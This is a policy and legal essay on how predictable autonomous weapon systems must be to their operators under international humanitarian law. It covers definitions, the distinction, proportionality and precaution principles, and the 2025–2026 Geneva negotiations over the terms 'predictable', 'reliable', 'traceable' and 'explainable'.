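# Which Behaviours of an Autonomous Weapon Must Be Predictable to Its Operator, and How Predictable They Must Be

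## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to predict them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed the wider category for more than ten years under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Nobody approves each strike, so whoever activates the weapon has to judge beforehand what it will do. Predictability usually means how well a person can make that judgement, and the term now appears in proposals for new law. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*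 (2026), by the Turkish broadcaster A News. Such a prohibition needs to specify how predictable a weapon must be, because the word "unpredictable" does not set a threshold.

### What counts as autonomous

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, but most definitions share a core. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and attribute it to the US Department of Defense (DoD), the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. On this view, a weapon is autonomous when it performs the critical functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets on its own. The DoD defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss these weapons in Geneva, uses similar words in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December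 2025* (2025), and adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set the parameters of its targets.

A drone that flies itself for hundreds of kilometres is not autonomous in this sense if a person picks the target and gives the order to fire. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), looks at functions because autonomous navigation raises few legal worries but autonomous targeting raises many. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence either. Those in service in 2019 generally ran on simple rules, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019).

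The most familiar case is the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many warships carry. In its automatic mode it searches for fast incoming objects and fires on those that fit its threat criteria, while the crew watches and can stop it. The other standard example is the loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One such munition is the Israeli-made Harpy. Its crew launches it towards an area, and when its receiver picks up a radar signal that matches a stored signature, it dives on the transmitter. That signature is a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the system treats as a target. A 2017 SIPRI survey cited by the ICRC counted 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

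Some governments and scholars have defined autonomy more narrowly. A former British definition reserved the word "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and other definitions require a system that can alter its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that requiring this ability makes every autonomous weapon unpredictable by definition, because a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field could hardly pass the tests that the law requires before use. The functional definition leaves open whether autonomous weapons are predictable, but it is broad. It covers both landmines and drone swarms, and Lundgren and Wood think it would even cover a propaganda chatbot that picks out people online and sends them messages. Weapons that differ so much are unlikely to need the same degree of predictability.

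### What the user does not know

The person who fires an ordinary weapon chooses what to hit. A cruise missile may take an hour to arrive, but someone picked the building before launch. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, an area and perhaps a period, and the weapon's processing of what its sensors detect then determines the exact object, time and place of the strike. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, treats this as the key feature of autonomous weapons. The ICRC concludes from this that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, however well it is built.

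How much an operator can predict depends on the weapon and where it is used. A warship's air-defence gun stays on the ship, fires at objects flying towards it, and often runs in automatic mode only briefly. Its crew cannot say which missile will come or when, but they can predict a good deal about what the gun will shoot at and where. The crew of a loitering munition that attacks radars knows much less. They don't know whether any radar will transmit, which one, or what stands beside the antenna. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, the people behind an attack are expected to have judged such things in advance.

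### Predictability and its neighbours

The ICRC separates reliability from predictability, which people conflate in everyday talk about whether a weapon "works". Reliability is how consistently a system functions as its makers intended, without failures. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will function in given circumstances of use, including the effects that will follow. In the narrow sense, this means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing the outcome of activating the system at a particular time and place.

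A good anti-personnel landmine is reliable because it goes off every time something heavy enough steps on it, and predictable in the narrow sense because its trigger is known. It is unpredictable in the broad sense because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. A mine that kills a farmer ten years later has worked as designed. The ICRC attributes the indiscriminate harm that led to the 1997 ban on these mines to this broad unpredictability, which more reliable mines would not have reduced.

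Understandability is the third property. Holland Michel (2020) pairs it with predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). On this account, military AI should do what people expect (predictability) and do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). This pairing overlaps somewhat with the ICRC's narrow sense of predictability, because knowing a system's process already means understanding something about it. Keeping foresight and explanation apart is clearer, because either is possible without the other. A landmine's mechanism is easy to explain, but nobody can foresee who its victims will be. Conversely, a pattern-recognition program may have such a long and steady record in familiar conditions that its users can foresee its output well, though nobody can explain how it reaches that output.

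Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and two equally accurate systems can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose engineers test two cameras on the same 1,000 vehicles, using each to sort military trucks from civilian ones, and each sorts 950 correctly. Both are 95 per cent accurate. The first camera misread all fifty vehicles that passed at dusk and no others, while the second camera's fifty mistakes follow no pattern that anyone can find. A soldier who has seen the results can predict what the first camera will report for any vehicle at any hour, including when the report will be false. The soldier can predict only that roughly one in twenty of the second camera's reports will be wrong. If nobody thought to check the time of day, however, the first camera is no more predictable in practice than the second.

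Predictability covers mistakes as well as successes. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. The paper adds that a system free of design errors can still produce a formally correct result that nobody wanted or could have foreseen at deployment. An accuracy score would miss this problem. Mistakes that people know about beforehand are much easier to manage, as two examples from Holland Michel's later work on faulty data illustrate, reported in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. If testing shows that a targeting camera can mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for it. If an infrared sensor registers a cluster of hot radiators as people, and this never happened in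 testing, they have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over.

### Behaviour, surroundings and effects

The question of what an autonomous weapon will do can have three meanings. It can be about the system's behaviour given a certain input, such as how it classifies an object, which route it chooses or whether it fires. It can be about the system's encounter with its environment, meaning which inputs it will meet. Or it can be about the effects, meaning who or what the weapon strikes, when and where. A good prediction of behaviour does not guarantee a good prediction of effects, because the effects also depend on the encounter.

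Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that a civilian radar is transmitting in the area where a loitering munition will circle, and a one in fifty chance that the munition would match such a radar to its target profile. The chance that it attacks a civilian radar is then at most one in five hundred. Engineers can measure the one in fifty on a test range, but not the one in ten, which depends on where and when the munition is used. If the area turns out to be full of civilian radars, the risk rises towards one in fifty or beyond, because each radar adds another chance of error, even though the munition has not changed. This higher figure still doesn't account for whether anyone is next to the radar.

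The ICRC also says, more generally, that predictability is not built into a technical design. A robot that behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes or its owners move it to another.

### Predictable to whom

Any of several people might predict what an autonomous weapon will do. The designer knows its architecture and the intentions behind it. The tester has performance figures for the conditions tested. The commander, who decides on the attack, knows the area, the enemy and something about where the civilians are. The operator, who activates or supervises the weapon, has some training on it and a screen to monitor. In a small unit, the commander and the operator may be the same person.

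Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because they vary with the surroundings and with how well the people involved can understand the system. The same weapon can be fairly predictable to an engineer who worked on it for six years and hard to predict for a corporal who received it last month. But the corporal may predict it better in a particular village if the engineer doesn't know, for example, that the market is on Thursdays.

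In judging an attack, the foresight of the people who plan it and carry it out has to come first. This is because, as Richard Moyes of Article 36 says in a podcast, the human users are responsible for using a system appropriately in a specific context. In its comments on the Geneva draft, Article 36 asks for a "sufficient functional understanding" of the system and of the place where it will operate, enough to know what will trigger the use of force. It does not conclude that users must read source code. The designer's and the tester's knowledge still matters, but it helps in an attack only as far as it reaches the user in a usable form. A requirement that a weapon be "predictable" is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify who must be able to predict it.

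### Why nobody can ask for certainty

The ethicist Wendell Wallach told the Geneva delegates in April 2016 that "nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable". In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he argued that everything else is predictable only to a degree, which one can in theory express as a probability. Wallach considered a weapon predictable if, within the task limits it was designed for, it will behave as anticipated and produce the intended result. An unexpected event can disrupt even a very predictable system.

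Armed forces already use weapons whose effects they cannot predict exactly. An artillery crew can predict only a zone around the aiming point and the odds that a shell will land inside it, and some shells fail to explode. Artillery is still considered lawful. But the crew chooses the aiming point, and the scatter around it follows a pattern that gunners have measured many times. With an autonomous weapon, it is also uncertain which object will become the target, and often no one has measured that uncertainty under the relevant conditions. Artillery therefore shows that the law can tolerate some uncertainty, but not that it can tolerate this kind. Wallach accepted that predictability is a matter of degree and still called for a broad prohibition.

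Some of the additional uncertainty comes from complex software. Wallach observes that programs ship with thousands of errors, known and unknown, and that each repair or new feature can change behaviour in ways that only further testing would reveal. Components that learn from data add more uncertainty, because their makers did not write the rules they use to classify things and often cannot say what those rules are. The DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers, warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. A system that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to predict, because it changes after it has passed its tests. Wallach thought it impossible to keep retesting such a system.

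Other sources of unpredictability lie outside the machine. Autonomous systems need data that match what they were developed on, and UNIDIR (2021), announcing Holland Michel's study of data problems, described conflict as harsh, dynamic and adversarial, conditions that make such a match hard to count on. Weather and ruined buildings can break that match, and an adversary can break it deliberately with decoys, camouflage or false signals that exploit whatever the sensors respond to. Spazian and colleagues also point to hidden interactions, inside a large system or between the members of a swarm, that can set off unplanned feedback loops. They consider these more likely where the systems rely on machine learning.

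Engineers can reduce some of this unpredictability, and users can limit much of the rest. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law in any but the simplest settings, but it accepts that limits on the task, area, duration and environment make the consequences more predictable. The weapon's behaviour is then bounded, meaning that its limits are known in advance even though its details are not. Boulanin quotes a similar definition, under which the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft is predictable although its individual actions may not be. For example, a commander may not care which route a drone takes across an empty stretch of sea, so long as it stays over the sea.

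In the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), the speaker asks what "predictability" requires, counts it among the demands on these weapons that are open to interpretation, and doubts that focusing on it will do much to reduce awful outcomes. This is a fair criticism of the bare word, since a weapon can be entirely predictable and still do something terrible, as the landmine shows. The requirement should therefore specify which behaviours the operator and the commander must be able to foresee, and how well they must foresee each one. The choice of target, for example, plainly matters more than the choice between forty harmless routes. For each behaviour, the requirement would set a tolerance, which is the highest probability of a specified wrong outcome that it allows. The tolerance would be tied to the operating situation: the environment,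 the likely presence of civilians, the adversary, the duration, the area and the communications.

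## What a person must be able to foresee before an attack

Operators and commanders need to foresee whatever the law requires them to judge before they use force. These duties come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rules on attacks follow three principles. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to check their targets and keep civilian harm as low as they feasibly can. These principles also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states. The word "predictable" does not appear in the rules, so any legal requirement of predictability must be inferred from them.

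### From legal duties to machine behaviour

The law places its duties on people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the states in the GGE agreed in 2019 that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. States disagree about how far people may rely on machines to carry out these duties. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI report that draws on a workshop with 27 legal experts, describes two positions. The United States and the United Kingdom see no legal bar to heavy reliance, provided that decisions still reflect human agency and people remain accountable. Other states hold that the rules require judgements of context that no programmer can turn into technical indicators. On either view, a person has to decide whether the weapon is good enough for the attack at hand.

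Second, this person must judge the attack before it happens. Article 51 concerns civilian harm that "may be expected" and military advantage that is "anticipated". With an autonomous weapon, the last chance to judge is often the moment of activation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, treats every engagement as an attack that begins at activation. The United States has argued that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack at all, and that a single firing may be only part of one. This dispute affects how many separate legal assessments the commander must make, but it has little effect on their timing, because if nobody can intervene after activation, every assessment has to come before it. An operator who sees each target and has time to stop the weapon can leave some of the judgement until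 later.

Third, the judgement concerns the attack's effects. The rules deal with what the attacker strikes, how many civilians are killed or injured, what damage the attack causes and what advantage it brings. They do not mention flight paths, search patterns or software.

A person must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, but needs to foresee its behaviour only where the effects depend on it. For example, they must be able to foresee how the weapon will tell a troop carrier from a fuel truck, but not the order in which it will search an empty valley, unless that order changes what it strikes or how long it stays active.

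The ICRC's wider demand is that users should be able to understand, predict and explain what an autonomous weapon does. Prediction requires some understanding of how the weapon works. A crew that drops a guided bomb needs to know whether it follows a laser or satellite signals, because smoke can block the laser and false signals can mislead satellite guidance. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot foresee how fog or a decoy will affect it without knowing what its sensors respond to.

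A requirement to explain the software is harder to derive from the three principles. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute article *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that an AI system may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce a disaster. This is a good reason to distrust predictions about untested conditions. But if a commander can predict the effects well in the conditions of the attack, the principles do not obviously require an explanation as well.

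### Distinction: what, where and when

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives, and Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

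Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must know what kinds of object it may strike, including those it may strike by mistake. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier. If the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, activating it is an indiscriminate attack. The same is true if the user does not know what else might trigger it.

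The user also needs to know roughly where and when the weapon will strike, because an object can gain or lose its military character. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their status seldom changes. A civilian lorry is a military objective only while an army is using it for something like carrying soldiers to the front. The risk of error also depends on the type of target. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

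Experts at the SIPRI workshop disagreed about how exactly the user must foresee a strike. Some thought it enough to foresee the type of target and the area, while others thought the user must also foresee the precise place and time. The United States takes the more permissive view and accepts that a weapon may strike targets its user did not know of at activation. The precision required seems to depend on the target. An area and a period are enough for a tank in an empty desert, since it will almost certainly be a lawful target throughout both. But if a lorry carries soldiers in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon, the user must foresee the hour of the strike, because the lorry may stop being a lawful target during the day.

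Foreseeing what an autonomous weapon will do is hardest when its targets are people. Article 41 prohibits attacks on combatants who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. A soldier's status can change within seconds, and there is no single agreed gesture of surrender. The ICRC points out that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. Bruun and colleagues report that some states and experts regard this problem as a limit of present recognition technology, which may one day match or surpass human recognition. If tests showed that it did, an operator could foresee that the weapon would hold fire on protected combatants, and this legal objection would weaken.

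The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess the lawfulness of all possible strikes, whoever or whatever may trigger them, across the whole area and period of activity. The same paper limits this duty to reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances, and elsewhere requires a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. Without these limits, nobody could fulfil the duty, because almost any sensor can misread almost anything. The ICRC advises restricting the targets, area and duration until few enough outcomes remain for a person to assess.

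### Proportionality: how many strikes and how much harm

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I prohibit an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. To apply this rule, a commander must estimate the civilian harm from each possible strike. The estimate must include reasonably foreseeable reverberating effects, such as the consequences of damage to a city's critical infrastructure.

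An average civilian toll can hide a disproportionate strike. Suppose an enemy missile launcher is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are deserted, and the tenth adjoins a crowded market, where a strike would kill about twenty civilians. The expected toll is two deaths. If twenty deaths would be excessive for destroying the launcher but two would not, the attack looks lawful on average but is unlawful under the ICRC's approach, because one of the possible strikes would be disproportionate. The commander would have to remove the tenth site from the search area. The duty of precautions would probably require this anyway, if it were feasible.

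The number of strikes also matters, because the advantage from each one may depend on the others. When loitering munitions attack several radars to open a path through an enemy's air defences, the strikes form one larger attack, and the ICRC accepts that a commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole. Unconnected strikes must each be justified separately. The advantage of a strike can also disappear over time. Destroying a radar before an air raid may save the aircraft, but destroying an identical one after the war has moved elsewhere may achieve little. A commander who does not know how many targets a weapon will attack, or over what period, can hardly judge the advantage of the strikes.

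### Precautions: whether anyone can stop it

Article 57 requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify targets, and to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. It also requires them to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

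To fulfil this last duty, the user must know beforehand whether a warning sign would reach anyone and whether that person could intervene before the strike. A cancel button is of little use to an operator who sees the target half a second before impact. The user must also know what the weapon would do if communications failed.

States disagree about whether someone must always be able to intervene. Some read Article 57(2)(b) as requiring human involvement while the weapon applies force. Germany has argued that precautions do not necessarily require physical control at all times, if users have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and within the law. It also accepts that a weapon may deactivate itself. The user therefore has to foresee more of the weapon's behaviour when people are less able to intervene.

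If nobody watches the weapon, nothing "becomes apparent" to anyone, and the duty to cancel might never arise. The ICRC closes this possible loophole by relying on the duty to choose suitable means. If another weapon would feasibly allow a person to intervene or to warn civilians, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use that weapon instead. To make this choice, the commander must be able to compare the likely effects of the autonomous weapon with those of the alternatives.

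### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires. According to *Rule 12. Indiscriminate attacks* in the ICRC's study of customary law, this definition applies in both international and non-international conflicts. A weapon whose normal or expected uses all fall under the definition is indiscriminate by nature, and using it is always unlawful. Other weapons are indiscriminate only in some circumstances. For example, a radar-hunting munition might be lawful over a naval battle but indiscriminate over a busy civilian port.

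The ICRC compares activating an autonomous weapon without being able to anticipate its effects to firing a shell without knowing where it will land. In both cases, the person cannot direct the weapon at a target or limit its effects. In May 2021, the ICRC therefore called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose design or use means that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also proposed banning the use of autonomous weapons against people and limiting the targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use for the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes with approval that a draft text before the GGE that year would prohibit using these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit their effects.

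The comparison is persuasive in extreme cases. The experts at the SIPRI workshop broadly agreed that the law already prohibits a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning during use. Several thought these weapons were indiscriminate regardless of how they were used, while a few thought self-learning could make a weapon more reliable if it was tested and reviewed first. Others doubted that unpredictability alone could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, because how much unpredictability is acceptable depends on the context.

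The ICRC's case against complex swarms is weaker. The ICRC argues that users could predict a swarm's performance only through probability distributions, which would hardly let a commander anticipate the effects. But gunners also rely on probability distributions. The test is whether someone has measured the distribution in relevant conditions and whether its worst likely outcomes are lawful. Many swarms may fail this test, but probabilistic behaviour alone would not make them fail.

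### Soldiers and mines

The law tolerates other imperfectly predictable means of war besides artillery. Soldiers panic or misread gestures, and the people who lay mines never see the vehicles that set them off. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more predictability from autonomous weapons.

Mines are the closest comparison, but the law allows them only within limits. In 1907, states agreed that automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless when the user loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they could stay active. Most states later decided that these measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them, but anti-vehicle mines are not subject to a similar ban. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits some weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition detects and engages a single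 object and can destroy and deactivate itself. These treaties restrict a weapon's design and use without requiring the user to know which vehicle will trigger it. They therefore suggest that users should have to know the limits on what a weapon can do, but not its exact target.

Soldiers are a harder comparison, because a frightened nineteen-year-old may be less predictable than a machine. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby suggests that people can identify a human error, understand it and learn from it, whereas it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong inside an AI system. How much this matters depends on the machine, since engineers can probably reconstruct why a simple signature-matching weapon fired. People also often explain their own mistakes badly.

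The law of armed conflict addresses soldiers as well as their commanders. A commander who sends a patrol into a village does not have to foresee every encounter, because the soldiers must judge each one and hold fire if someone surrenders. If the commander sends an autonomous weapon instead, no soldier will be there to make that judgement, so the commander must make it in advance or restrict the weapon so that no such judgement is needed.

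If a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers in similar conditions, the commander would have a good reason to prefer it. But the commander would still have to judge whether the conditions of the attack resemble those in which the weapon's error rate was measured.

According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts appear to agree that an incident caused by an error does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the party took enough care, though the standard of care is unclear. Commanders may act in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. IHL sets no maximum failure rate for weapons.

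### Human intent and its outcome

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report on a meeting with independent experts in August 2017, also makes an ethical argument for predictability. People's moral responsibility for the force they use depends on a link between what they intend and what happens, and predictability helps to maintain that link. A soldier with a remote-controlled weapon can intend to hit a particular armoured vehicle at a particular place and moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon intends only that it hit vehicles matching a signature, somewhere in an area, within the next few hours. If the user cannot predict even that much, the outcome is hardly the user's doing, morally.

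This ethical argument goes beyond the law in two ways. First, it favours tighter limits on how long a weapon operates and over what area. A weapon that hunted tanks across an empty desert for a month might strike only lawful targets, but by the fourth week its commander would hardly intend any particular strike.

The second objection concerns reasons. A person may spare a lawful target because killing would be pointless or cruel, whereas a weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile. Fitting the profile explains why the weapon struck a particular soldier but does not justify the strike. Better prediction cannot solve this problem, because critics hold that even a weapon that attacked combatants predictably and reliably could violate their dignity by leaving the decision to a machine. The remedy for this objection is a ban on using such weapons against people, not a lower tolerance for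 error.

Supporters of these weapons reply that results matter more than process, and that precise machines might spare civilians. The ICRC considers this claim contentious without supporting evidence, and dependent on context. Commanders using other weapons also do not intend each death individually, since they may order an attack on a group, and some participants in the debate thought it hard to identify the point at which human agency is lost. The argument about human agency therefore shows which limits to tighten, but not how far. Some states and the ICRC find legal support for it in the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. Others dispute that reading.

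### The facts to foresee

The experts at the SIPRI workshop listed six kinds of information that a user should have. They are the categories of people or objects the weapon could attack, what determines whether and when it fires, which features of the environment affect it, how and when the user can interact with it, what bears on the attack's lawfulness, and the risks of error. The number of strikes is not a separate item, although proportionality depends on it. With that added, the three principles require a person to be able to foresee the following:

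- **What the weapon may strike**, including the kinds of object or person it may strike by mistake (Articles 48, 51 and 52).
- **Where it may strike**, at least as an area within which the person can assess the possible targets and the civilians near them.
- **When it may strike**, and whether a target's status or the presence of civilians could change during that period.
- **How many strikes it may carry out**, and whether they serve one military purpose or several.
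- **How much civilian harm may follow**, directly or through reverberating effects, and for what military advantage (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)).
- **Whether someone can cancel or suspend the attack**, how quickly, and what the weapon will do if nobody can reach it (Article 57(2)(b)).
- **What could upset these expectations**, such as weather, malfunction or enemy deception.

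## What states agreed and disputed in Geneva

IHL gives commanders duties they can fulfil only if a weapon is predictable enough, but it has no separate predictability requirement. The GGE tried to draft one. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that his team revised as the talks went on. The group decides by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 member states could block a passage.

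One clause of the draft, whose paragraph number changed between versions, explicitly addressed predictability. It asked states to ensure that autonomous weapons are predictable and reliable, and in most versions also traceable and explainable. A system is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards what it did and with what data, and explainable if people can understand why it produced a given output.

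### A clause that disappeared and came back

An early version of the clause called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 contained none of these terms. It called instead for the people responsible for a weapon's use to be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in attack nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

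Human Rights Watch, which had quoted the older wording in a statement to the group, asked the chair to restore it, arguing that the four characteristics are essential to meaningful human control over the use of force. The December text weakened the wording on predictability less than this suggests, since an effect that people can anticipate is to that extent predictable. The greater loss was on traceability, because the draft no longer required states to build weapons whose actions an investigator could reconstruct, although it still required them to investigate incidents.

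By July 2026 the clause was back in the draft of the group's final report, but it had moved from the measures for human judgement and control to those for a weapon's whole life cycle, which also included testing and training. The ICRC valued it there as a way to make human control meaningful and put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The chair suggested further changes in August, and the group argued about them in September.

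| Version | What had to be predictable | Qualifier | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rolling text | The weapon's effects, to those responsible for its use | "adequately" | Reliable, traceable, explainable |
| 18 December 2025 | Clause absent; users must be able to anticipate effects | "adequately" (before "anticipated") | None |
| Draft report, July 2026 | The critical functions | "adequately" | Reliable, traceable, explainable |
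| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | The critical functions, and the weapon's functioning and effects | None | Reliable, traceable, explainable |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | "Predictable" only in the second half of the clause, which in August had covered functioning and effects | None before "predictable" | "Adequately" reliable; traceable |

The August wording, as delegations quoted it, no longer included the phrase "those responsible for their use". That was a loss, because a weapon can be predictable to its designer but not to the person who activates it.

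### Why some states wanted the terms and others resisted them

States debated the clause in open session on 2 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records their arguments in a series of unofficial transcripts made by speech-recognition software.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms. Under another paragraph of the draft, people would decide from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they cannot decide this without predictability, because they must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and that the decision means little without reliability, because the weapon must consistently behave as anticipated. It also thought that the individual accountability and effective investigations called for in later paragraphs would be impossible without traceability and explainability.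 It described the terms as the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. The ICRC agreed and called them "bridging concepts" that help users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

India was willing to accept "predictable" and "reliable" after some rewording, because human judgement has to ensure that a weapon performs in line with the anticipated effects of an attack. It had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", saying that they are not terms of IHL, that states interpret them differently, and that nobody really knows what they would mean for weapon design. Pakistan's reasoning gives this division some support, since predictability and reliability help the person who decides before an attack, while traceability and explainability mainly help the people who investigate it afterwards. Italy also saw an earlier use for explainability, because people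 who understand how a system reaches an outcome can find and correct its biases.

Russia said that it still did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the use of the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but warned against turning concepts without an agreed definition into absolute or uniform technical requirements. Its main criterion was whether the people in charge could make informed decisions. China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" because it thought that international rules should not intrude on national jurisdiction or ignore states' different military circumstances.

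The complaint about definitions has some merit. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon debate, the United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable" in technical usage generally means that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output, not that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. This meaning is close to explainability. Delegations that defended the word for the sake of accountability may therefore have expected too much from it, since an investigator can learn from a logged decision why a weapon fired without learning who should answer for the strike.

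Nottingham University, an observer, proposed definitions the next day. It defined predictability as "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance of [LAWS] under foreseeable conditions of use". Norway thought the group could manage without exhaustive definitions, because it was proposing elements for later negotiators to develop. Agreed definitions would meet Russia's stated objection but not China's, and they would not settle how predictable a weapon has to be.

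The United States raised a more basic objection. The paragraph containing the clause began by asking states to ensure that people can understand these weapons' capabilities, limitations and effects. The American delegate replied that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and that the paragraph needed a link to the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States proposed that states should, as appropriate, test and evaluate these weapons to assess their reliability, so that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects and use them in compliance with the rules on attack.

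This version differs less from the others than the dispute suggests, because someone who understands a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances can already predict a good deal. Its weakness is that testers would assess reliability, and a landmine would pass that test.

Several delegations also disputed the assumption that the text should be limited to existing law. Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland and the ICRC cited the convention's 1996 protocol on landmines, which repeats the general rules of IHL and adds specific restrictions that go beyond them. Norway conceded that the measures in the paragraph "may not be direct obligations" under IHL, but noted that the word "should" left states free to treat them as practical advice. The landmine protocol is a precedent for the group to propose new technical requirements, but it does not show that the four terms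 were clear enough to serve as such requirements.

A joint delegation from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed spreading the substance of the labels "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" across the text, because their meaning was uncertain. It described predictability as an "implicit operational necessity", since nobody can take precautions or weigh civilian harm without foreseeing the effects of an attack. In its view, the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapons covered explainability. Only traceability was not properly covered, and a sentence asking states to keep operational logs would cover it. Most of the clause's content would then remain in the text even if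 states failed to reach consensus on the clause. This is the most useful proposal of the debate for someone drafting a requirement, because a duty to keep logs is much easier to check than a duty to be "traceable".

### Critical functions, operation or effects

The July draft applied the phrase "adequately predictable and reliable" to the critical functions. In August the chair extended predictability to the weapon's effects and called their earlier omission an inconsistency. The ICRC welcomed the change because it made clear that all four terms applied to both functioning and effects.

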